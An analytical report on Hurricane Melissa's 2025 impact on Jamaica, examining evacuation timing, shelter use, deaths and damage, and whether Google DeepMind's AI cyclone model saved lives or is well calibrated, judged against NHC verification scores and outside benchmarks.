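The Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency (CDEMA) took the earliest step. Its *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report No. 19 (Final)* (2025) dates that step to the hour in which NHC named the storm, when the official forecast reached only 70 knots. The Pan American Health Organization's *Situation Report 1 Jamaica* (2025) dates the hurricane watch and the hospital restrictions to 23 October. Melissa was not yet a hurricane when these steps were taken or when the hurricane warning was issued, so all of them were responses to a forecast.

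Restricting the hospitals to emergencies for five days did not free enough beds at every hospital. Savanna-la-Mar hospital, in the parish where Melissa came ashore, was still over capacity on 28 October, according to PAHO's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #2* (2025). By then every public health centre in the country had closed.

The evacuation order came later. Bello and colleagues describe it as a response to Melissa reaching Category 4, which happened early on the 26th. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Mandatory Evacuation Order for Specified Vulnerable Communities* (2025) cites the same section of the disaster law as the threatened-area declaration of the 24th, so the government could probably have issued the order up to two days sooner.

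Accounts differ on its date. Bello and colleagues give 26 October in one chapter and 27 October in another. The Gleaner (2025), a Jamaican newspaper, reports that Prime Minister Andrew Holness issued it on Sunday, 26 October. The disaster agency posted its own notice the next day, which may explain the later date.

### Who had to leave?

The order covered Riverton City, New Haven and Taylor Land in St Andrew; Rocky Point and Portland Cottage in Clarendon; Old Harbour Bay in St Catherine; and Port Royal in Kingston. It did not include the number of people living in these places. The government was preparing to relocate up to 50,000 people, according to The Gleaner's *Up to 50,000 Jamaicans could be relocated, says McKenzie* (2025), but that was a planning figure for the whole island, not the number of people ordered to leave.

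None of the seven places is in St Elizabeth or Westmoreland, the two south-western parishes that the official forecast had pointed to for days. Those two parishes later accounted for 42% of the estimated damage, compared with about 8% for the four parishes under the order.

The government seems to have chosen the places for their flood risk. Desmond McKenzie, the minister in charge of the response, warned on the 26th that many communities "will not survive the flooding" and that no part of Kingston was immune, K24 Digital reported. The concern about rain was reasonable, since the Meteorological Service's wettest station over the five days of the storm was in St Catherine, with 668 mm. But the highest wind the service recorded in Kingston was 63 mph, compared with 131 mph at New Hope.

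Flood risk does not fully explain the choice, though. The Meteorological Service forecast a storm surge of 9 to 13 feet along a stretch of the south coast that included St Elizabeth. The order did not cover Black River, a coastal town there. Wind, surge and river flooding all hit the town, and Bello and colleagues found the most catastrophic damage of their field visits there. In ODPEM's *Mandatory Evacuation Order Issued for Several South Coast Communities* (2025), Holness urges people in low-lying and flood-prone areas generally to protect their property and prepare an evacuation plan, so in the west each household had to decide for itself whether to leave.

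### How many people moved before the storm?

On the morning of 27 October, 972 people were in shelters, including only 27 in St Elizabeth and 32 in Westmoreland. Michigan Public reported that the transport minister, Daryl Vaz, called the total "way, way below what is required for a Category 5 hurricane". That evening, 133 of about 880 shelters were occupied, according to RNZ (2025).

McKenzie told reporters that the total had passed 6,000 by Tuesday morning. The parish figures that the Jamaica Observer (2025) published with this total add up to only about 4,700, so some were probably out of date. They include 289 people in St Elizabeth, where other residents were phoning to ask for transport to shelters. The authorities had already suspended the evacuation service because the storm was too close, but McKenzie told local officials to send whatever vehicles they could.

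Far more people went to shelters after Melissa struck than before. Shelters held almost 15,000 people on Tuesday evening, according to The Gleaner's *Almost 15,000 Jamaicans in emergency shelters arising from Melissa* (2025), and over 25,000 on Wednesday, when McKenzie expected more (The Gleaner, 2025). At most about a quarter of the people in shelters on Wednesday had arrived before landfall. The rest probably included many whose homes the storm had just wrecked.

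Melissa's slow approach also helped. On Sunday the government expected landfall late on Monday or early on Tuesday, but the storm arrived after noon on Tuesday. Some people who went to shelters in the last hours may have reached them in time only because of the delay.

Bello and colleagues say that no definitive national figure exists for evacuations before the storm, but their summary table lists 972 "persons evacuated". This is the number of people in shelters on Monday morning, more than 24 hours before landfall, so it is certainly too low as a total. Shelter counts also leave out people who went to stay with friends or relatives.

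### Why did others stay?

Some people did not trust the shelters. Roy Brown, a resident of Port Royal, refused to leave despite the order, citing bad experiences with conditions in government shelters, according to The Independent's *Jamaican prime minister implores public to shelter from Hurricane Melissa* (2025). McKenzie tried to reassure people by saying that every shelter was clean and had a manager, and that police would patrol, according to MercoPress (2025).

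The shelters also had practical problems. Officials told Bello and colleagues of false rumours that shelters charged a fee. Some residents found a shelter shut because the manager had not arrived yet. Most shelters were schools, and a few school officials were reluctant to open them. McKenzie promised that the government would repair any school damaged while used as a shelter.

Experience of past hurricanes may have led Jamaicans to underestimate Melissa. In Arab News' *‘Not our first hurricane’*, a hotel manager said Jamaicans would be prepared because they had been through hurricanes before. But Evan Thompson, head of the Meteorological Service, pointed out that Hurricane Gilbert was a Category 3 storm when it hit Jamaica in 1988, and that Ivan and Beryl, both Category 4, never made landfall there. Even people who had lived through all three had not experienced a direct hit as strong as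 Melissa's.

These are individual accounts and officials' impressions, so they don't show how common each reason was. Even with a more accurate forecast, there would still have been locked shelters and people without a bus, but some of those who thought they had already been through storms as bad might have decided to leave.

### Deaths and damage

Jamaica's official count is 45 deaths, most in Westmoreland and St Elizabeth. It includes only deaths that investigators have tied to the storm's immediate physical effects, such as injuries from wind, floods or landslides, and is not broken down by cause. When CDEMA closed its operation on 19 December, officials were still investigating another 32 deaths, and 12 people were missing. The count was still 45 in NHC's post-storm report of February 2026.

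At least three people died before Melissa arrived. PAHO reported on 27 October that one had died of injuries suffered while preparing for the storm. PAHO's *Situation Report 9 Jamaica* (2025) includes three deaths from before landfall in its toll of 32 as of 3 November, so the final toll of 45 probably includes them.

Officials count later deaths from disease separately. By 10 December they had linked 12 deaths to an outbreak of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that spreads in contaminated floodwater, and had confirmed seven. Tetanus killed one more person. Adding all 13 of these deaths and the 32 under investigation would bring the toll to 90, twice the official figure.

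The usual damage figure, US$8.8 billion or about 41% of Jamaica's annual economic output, comes from a rapid World Bank estimate published about four weeks after landfall. The estimate combines computer modelling with reports from the ground and covers only physical damage, including $3.7 billion to homes and their contents and $2.9 billion to infrastructure. Africanews (2025) reported that the United Nations later put combined damage and losses at up to $15 billion. The UN's resident coordinator, Dennis Zulu, said that at least 120,000 buildings had lost their roofs.

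### Did the AI forecast save lives?

In its May 2026 post, Google DeepMind says that NHC, supported by the AI model, physics models and observations, gave Jamaica "unprecedented lead time", and that this let officials "coordinate evacuations effectively". The post then quotes Thompson on the value of early evacuation and better preparation: "It does actually save their lives." The quoted words do not mention AI, and the post omits a passage just before that sentence, so it is hard to tell exactly what "it" refers to.

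By September the claim was more specific. Ferran Alet told Hunt in an interview for Google's blog that "the additional day of warning" had allowed life-saving preparations in Jamaica. Alet did not say what the extra day was measured against, but said in the same interview that forecasting used to gain about one day of accuracy per decade and that WeatherNext made the same gain in a single step. The "additional day" may therefore be an average improvement over many storms, which Alet applied to Melissa.

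The word "effectively" is hard to reconcile with the shelter counts, the suspended transport and the ministers' worries. The claim about lives could still be true, because people can protect themselves without going to a public shelter. Showing that it is true would require evidence about the forecast, the decisions that followed, and the people who acted on those decisions.

Someone would have to work out what NHC would have forecast without the DeepMind model. Forecasters, preferably ones who did not know how the storm ended, could rewrite the forecasts using the guidance from 21 to 26 October with the model removed. They would most likely still forecast a major hurricane, but with a lower peak or a later intensification to Category 5.

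Such a change might not have altered any of Jamaica's main decisions. A hurricane warning requires only hurricane-force winds, and the forecast winds were far above that threshold. The threatened-area declaration followed from the warning. The evacuation order came after Melissa had reached Category 4, and the places it listed did not follow the forecast track.

The best evidence that the model made a difference is in CDEMA's final report. According to the report, successive advisories pointing to possible rapid intensification led national authorities to step up their preparations between 24 and 26 October. If a weaker forecast would have delayed the emergency centre or the shelters by a day, the model could deserve some credit for the earlier start. ODPEM's records of why it acted when it did would help settle this.

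An earlier decision then saves a life only if somebody acts on it who would otherwise have died. In rough terms:

lives saved = people who moved because of the extra warning × (risk of death at home − risk of death where they went)

A very generous estimate would be that the extra warning prevented eight or nine deaths. This assumes that all 6,000 people who went to shelters before landfall did so because of the extra warning, and that the shelters were perfectly safe. The six worst-hit parishes have about 635,000 residents. If all 45 deaths happened there, the death rate was about 7 per 100,000, or 0.4 deaths among 6,000 people. But people who go to shelters often live in more dangerous places, so their risk might have been 20 times higher, which gives the higher figure.

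This is an illustration, not an estimate of the model's effect. It leaves out people who went to relatives' homes, secured their roofs or stayed off the water, and those precautions may have mattered more than the shelters. The death rate also comes from a population that had been warned for days, so it understates the danger of an unannounced storm.

A comparison with Hurricane Gilbert looks more favourable. Bello and colleagues list 49 deaths in Jamaica from Gilbert, a weaker storm, which is four more than Melissa's official toll. Better warnings may partly explain the difference, but so may Melissa's track across the less densely populated west. Cotality, a property data company, estimates that a track 65 miles further east, through the crowded parishes around Kingston, would have caused $25–50 billion in damage.

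Bello and colleagues write that early warnings played "a pivotal role in reducing casualties" and that public adherence to them helped. They credit warnings in general and give no figure for the reduction. They also report officials' concern that compliance with the evacuation order was limited. No published study or official review appears to have estimated how many deaths the warning prevented, or what share of those prevented deaths was due to the AI model.

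They mainly recommend changes to what happens after a forecast arrives. They want Jamaica to forecast a storm's likely damage as well as its wind and rain, and to agree in advance which actions each forecast will trigger. They also want purpose-built shelters, so that the country relies less on schools. Under a plan like that, officials could have responded to NHC's early forecast of a Category 4 hurricane near western Jamaica by sending buses to St Elizabeth over the weekend, when the roads were still safe.

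## Does the Melissa forecast show that the model is reliable?

One correct forecast cannot show that a model's probabilities are reliable. Scores from whole seasons are better evidence, and the DeepMind model's scores are good. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average forecast was the most accurate guide to a storm's track up to three days ahead, and it was about as good as NHC's own forecast on intensity. But most of these scores are for the average forecast, while the Melissa forecast that made the model famous gave about an 80% chance that the storm, then at 60 knots, would reach Category 5. Few published tests measure the reliability of probabilities like that.

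### How much can one storm show?

A model is calibrated if the events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A single storm either reaches Category 5 or doesn't, so Melissa alone could not show whether 80% was the right probability.

The Melissa forecast provides a little evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose one model's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and another's come true only 50% of the time. A successful forecast like Melissa's is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from the first model. Someone who initially thought WeatherNext was equally likely to be either kind of model should now put the chance that it is the first kind at about 62%.

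Melissa's outcome is even weaker evidence of whether 80% or Google's "nearly 100%" was the better forecast, because it was at most 1.25 times as likely under the higher figure. A failed forecast would have been strong evidence against the higher figure, because forecasts should almost never fail at nearly 100% but should fail one time in five at 80%.

This arithmetic also assumes that someone picked Melissa as the test before knowing the outcome. Google DeepMind presents the storm as an example of the model's real-world impact, and would not have done so if the forecast had failed. If the overconfident model gave 80% odds to five storms in a season, there would be a 97% chance of at least one success to write about, so the existence of a success is almost no evidence that the model is reliable.

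Papin's counts predate the outcome, but people still chose afterwards which storm to talk about.

### A small example with false alarms

Imagine ten storms, five of which reach Category 5, and two models that forecast all of them three days ahead.

| Model | Odds of Category 5 | Storms given those odds | Reached Category 5 | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
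| B | 80% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Model A is calibrated in this sample, since four of its five 80% forecasts came true and one of its five 20% forecasts did. Model B gave every storm an 80% chance of reaching Category 5, and only half did. The models would seem equally good if we looked only at A's four successful 80% forecasts, because B gave those storms the same odds. But B had five false alarms, while A had one.

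A's false alarm is not a fault. If all its 80% forecasts came true over a long period, its odds would be too low.

The Brier score combines the hits and false alarms in one number:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.16 and model B scores 0.34. Model B's confident forecasts are worse than forecasting 50% for every storm, which would score 0.25.

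Ten storms are still too few to judge a real model. If a calibrated model gave ten storms 80% odds, there would be a 12% chance that six or fewer reached Category 5. If the true rate were only 60%, there would be a 17% chance that eight or more reached Category 5. Reducing the standard error of the observed rate to 5 percentage points would take 64 separate storms. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, its second-highest annual total on record, so a test limited to that category and that ocean could take decades. Repeated forecasts of one storm don't help much, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

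Researchers can get a larger sample by including other oceans or testing more common events, such as rapid intensification. They can also test the average forecast, as NHC does.

### How did the model score in 2025?

In the *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) score the official forecast and the models on the same cases, so missing forecasts for difficult cases cannot improve a model's ranking. They include only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time, and they use the adjusted versions that forecasters had before their deadline. For the DeepMind model, they score the ensemble average.

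The table gives average errors, in nautical miles for track and knots for intensity. The physics model is ECMWF's main model for track and HAFS-A for intensity.

| Forecast | Lead time | DeepMind average | Official forecast | Physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| Atlantic track | 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic track | 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 |
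| Atlantic intensity | 1 day | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Atlantic intensity | 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Atlantic intensity | 5 days | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific track | 1 day | 27.5 | 27.3 | 35.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track | 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific track | 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | 1 day | 8.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | 3 days | 12.9 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
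| Eastern Pacific intensity | 5 days | 16.7 | 14.2 | 12.0 |

On Atlantic tracks, the model's errors were 15–18% smaller than NHC's from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its short-range lead slight. The advantage nearly disappeared at four days, and NHC's forecast was a little better at five. In the eastern Pacific, the model did best at long range, with errors 27% smaller than NHC's at four days and 22% smaller at five.

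The DeepMind model's intensity forecasts were less impressive. In the Atlantic, they closely matched the official forecast at most lead times, but at five days the fine-grid physics models (both versions of HAFS and the older HMON) had slightly smaller errors. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. HAFS-B was also better there at two and a half and three days, and HAFS-A's average error was 28% smaller at five days.

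The intensity scores may understate what the model can do now. The live system used the tracker that gave less accurate wind speeds until September 2025, so most of the season's forecasts probably used it.

These are small samples. The Atlantic comparison has 103 three-day track forecasts and only 59 five-day ones, from at most 11 named storms. One of those storms is Melissa, which accounted for at least 30 of the 240 forecasts that NHC issued in the Atlantic that year, so the season's average is not a fully independent check on the Melissa forecast.

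The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the DeepMind model was not yet available to NHC. The fifth eastern Pacific storm, Erick, would have been one of the season's best tests of the model. It intensified rapidly before striking southern Mexico, and NHC badly underestimated how much it would strengthen.

NHC's separate comparison of rapid intensification forecasts provides little information about the DeepMind model. It combines 2023, 2024 and 2025, but NHC had the model's live forecasts for only part of 2025, and the report's discussion of the results does not mention the model.

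### Which storms did it get wrong?

The verification report lists errors by storm only for the official forecast. NHC had large intensity errors for Humberto, which strengthened rapidly, and for Jerry, which didn't strengthen as predicted. The DeepMind model may have had the same errors, since forecasters were using it by then, but NHC's scores don't show whether it did.

Jerry would be a particularly useful case to check. If most of the ensemble's members predicted that it would become a strong hurricane, that would be the kind of false alarm missing from accounts of Melissa. The members' forecasts are in the Weather Lab archive.

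The evidence of bad track forecasts is clearer. On 22 October the model's average forecast took Melissa towards Hispaniola. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares forecasts of storm positions worldwide in 2025. Google's general weather model did worse than ECMWF's physics ensemble on about four of 41 storms. The paper does not name those storms, and a forecast can be worse than ECMWF's without having a large error.

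### Does the model gain a day?

The August 2026 *Nature* study tested the cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. For each year, the developers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so its training data didn't include the storms it was tested on. They compared its track forecasts with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and its intensity forecasts mainly with those from HAFS-A. They also compared it with a version of GenCast with corrected winds.

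Google DeepMind reports that, on average, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company reports a gain in lead time of more than 24 hours for track, intensity and the extent of strong winds.

In NHC's 2025 figures, the DeepMind model's three-day Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts from ECMWF's main model, with average errors of 66.5 and 65.2 nautical miles. Its three-day error on Atlantic intensity was smaller than HAFS-A's two-day error. At five days, however, it was level with ECMWF on track and with HAFS-A on intensity.

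The gain is also much smaller when measured against the official forecast, which is the one people in a storm's path receive. The model's three-day track error in the Atlantic equaled NHC's error at about 63 hours, a gain of roughly nine hours. The model showed no gain on intensity. So an "extra day" over other models does not mean the public hears about each hurricane a day sooner. But NHC's forecasters were already using the DeepMind model in 2025, so it had probably already made their forecasts somewhat more accurate.

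The developers also tested the model's contribution more directly, by adding it to the weighted averages of models that NHC uses as guidance. According to the *Peer Review File*, the new intensity average was more accurate than the existing one up to five days ahead, and one referee wrote that adding the model greatly improved both the track and intensity averages. This test is better evidence than a ranking of individual models that the model adds useful information, although it leaves out the human forecaster.

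John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez worked on NHC's verification report and also co-authored the *Nature* paper, so NHC and the developers are not entirely separate sources. But NHC's scoring rules are much older than the model, which limits how much this overlap could have affected the results.

### Was the comparison with HAFS fair?

One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the study compared the average of 50 DeepMind forecasts with a single HAFS run. Averaging gives the ensemble an advantage over a single run, because random errors in its members partly cancel out. In a well-calibrated ensemble, a single member's typical error is about 1.4 times the error of the ensemble average.

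The developers replied that their supplement compares individual ensemble members as well as averages. They also argued that the average is the natural single forecast from an ensemble, and that models such as HWRF were already tuned to give the best single run. The referee accepted that the revised paper mostly addressed the concerns.

The developers' argument is sound for a forecaster because it compares two tools the forecaster has. The DeepMind average is available in time, and HAFS takes too much computing power to run as a large ensemble. The comparison is weaker evidence that the AI model represents hurricanes better than HAFS does, because some of the AI model's lead may come from averaging.

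Another referee objected that the main comparison leaves out missed storms. It counts a case only if every model forecast the storm and the storm existed, so a model could score well by forecasting only the obvious storms. The referee asked for each model's hit rate. The developers declined because centres don't run regional models such as HAFS for every storm, and a missing run would look like a miss. They pointed instead to a second test that covers all forecast storms and penalises both misses and false alarms.

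The study used the share of ensemble members that intensified rapidly as the forecast probability, and counted the forecast as a "yes" if that share passed a threshold. A lower threshold catches more episodes but produces more false alarms. The developers plotted results for a range of thresholds, which is fairer than choosing the one with the best results. For the same share of episodes caught, the DeepMind model often had fewer false alarms than the leading physics models.

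The test in *Nature* covered only the first 24 hours of each forecast, in line with NHC practice. But on 23 October, when all 50 ensemble members predicted that Melissa would become a major hurricane, its rapid intensification was still about two days away. The *Nature* result is good evidence about the model's forecasts of strengthening over the next day, but it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are right several days ahead.

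The developers also found that the model's errors in wind speed tended to grow with the storm's actual strength. But its advantage over HAFS stayed about the same across weak and strong storms, so its average advantage did not come only from weak ones.

### What did outside researchers find?

The outside test closest to the Melissa forecast is a public benchmark for cyclone models, *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026). *TCBench* scored forecasts of storms from 2023 at lead times of up to five days. Its DeepMind forecasts came from Weather Lab and are labelled FNV3P2. That label refers to a version of the cyclone model, not the general weather model, but it may not be the exact version that ran during Melissa, and the forecasts were generated after the storms had happened.

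FNV3P2 had the smallest track errors at most lead times and largely outperformed the other models on intensity. The US physics ensemble, GEFS, was also among the best.

Gomez and colleagues tested predictions of rapid intensification in every 24-hour window of the five-day forecast, not only the first day. They used the Brier score to measure how well each model's probability, the share of ensemble members that predicted rapid intensification, matched what happened. FNV3P2 was one of only two models with meaningful skill. The other was Huawei's Pangu-Weather with an added correction for intensity, and its skill may be overstated because of how the researchers prepared its data.

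However, the standard for "skill" was low. The baseline assumed that each storm would change as past storms in the same region did on average, and an average storm does not intensify rapidly. Beating that baseline shows that the model's probabilities contain useful information, but a model could do so and still give an 80% chance of rapid intensification to storms that intensify rapidly only 60% of the time.

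The benchmark also leaves out storms that a model failed to forecast and storms it predicted that never formed. Only ECMWF's AIFS covered more than half of the possible cases, so the DeepMind model's scores come from less than half of them. Unlike NHC, the researchers did not limit the comparison to cases that every model had forecast, so some models may have been scored on easier storms than others.

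*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* is more critical, but it took wind speeds from the ordinary weather grid in Google's archived WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2025, not from the storm maps that supply the intensities NHC's forecasters see. The model predicted the probabilities of a storm's position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms. But its strongest winds were too weak, even compared with ECMWF's own coarse estimates of the weather at the time.

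The storm maps avoid that weakness, so it does not mean that the Category 5 odds for Melissa were too low. The study's other criticism, that the ensemble has calibration errors, may matter more. The study ranked what really happened against the ensemble's members. If the members had the right spread, the true value would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, but some ranks came up more often than others. The storm maps come from a closely related network, so their odds could have a similar fault, but the study did not test them.

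All the storms in this comparison had reached hurricane strength at some point, so a model that turned every weak storm into a hurricane would not score worse for it.

One of *Nature*'s referees had also independently evaluated the model's live forecasts. The referee wrote, without giving figures, that the model's probability forecasts for intensity and rapid intensification were better than those of existing models, and that live forecasting is a harder test than rerunning past storms.

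### Did 1,000 members make it better in 2026?

Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through 6 September 2026, the model's track forecasts had beaten NHC's official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts had been about as accurate as NHC's. A second good season makes it much less likely that the 2025 track results were luck.

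The larger ensemble probably contributed very little to that result. Increasing the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 independent members reduces the typical error of its average by only about 1%, because averaging 50 members already removes most of the random differences between them. Changes to the model or an easier set of storms would more likely explain a large improvement.

Adding members to an ensemble is especially useful for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a true probability of 1% in the model, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. An ensemble of 1,000 will almost always include it.

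A larger ensemble matters to people for whom a small risk is worth acting on. If a precaution costs $1,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. The smallest nonzero chance that 50 members can show is 2%, while 1,000 members can show 0.1%. The developers found that, for such users, 1,000-member forecasts seven days ahead were more valuable than 50-member forecasts five days ahead.

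Extra ensemble members cannot correct a fault that all the members share, such as giving an 80% chance to events that happen 60% of the time. In informal tests, the developers saw no significant gain from using more than four networks.

Testing the model's reliability would require choosing storms by their forecasts rather than their outcomes. A researcher could take every storm in the Weather Lab archive that the model gave at least a 70% chance of becoming a major hurricane three days later, then count how many did. The list would include Melissa and any storms that stayed weak.
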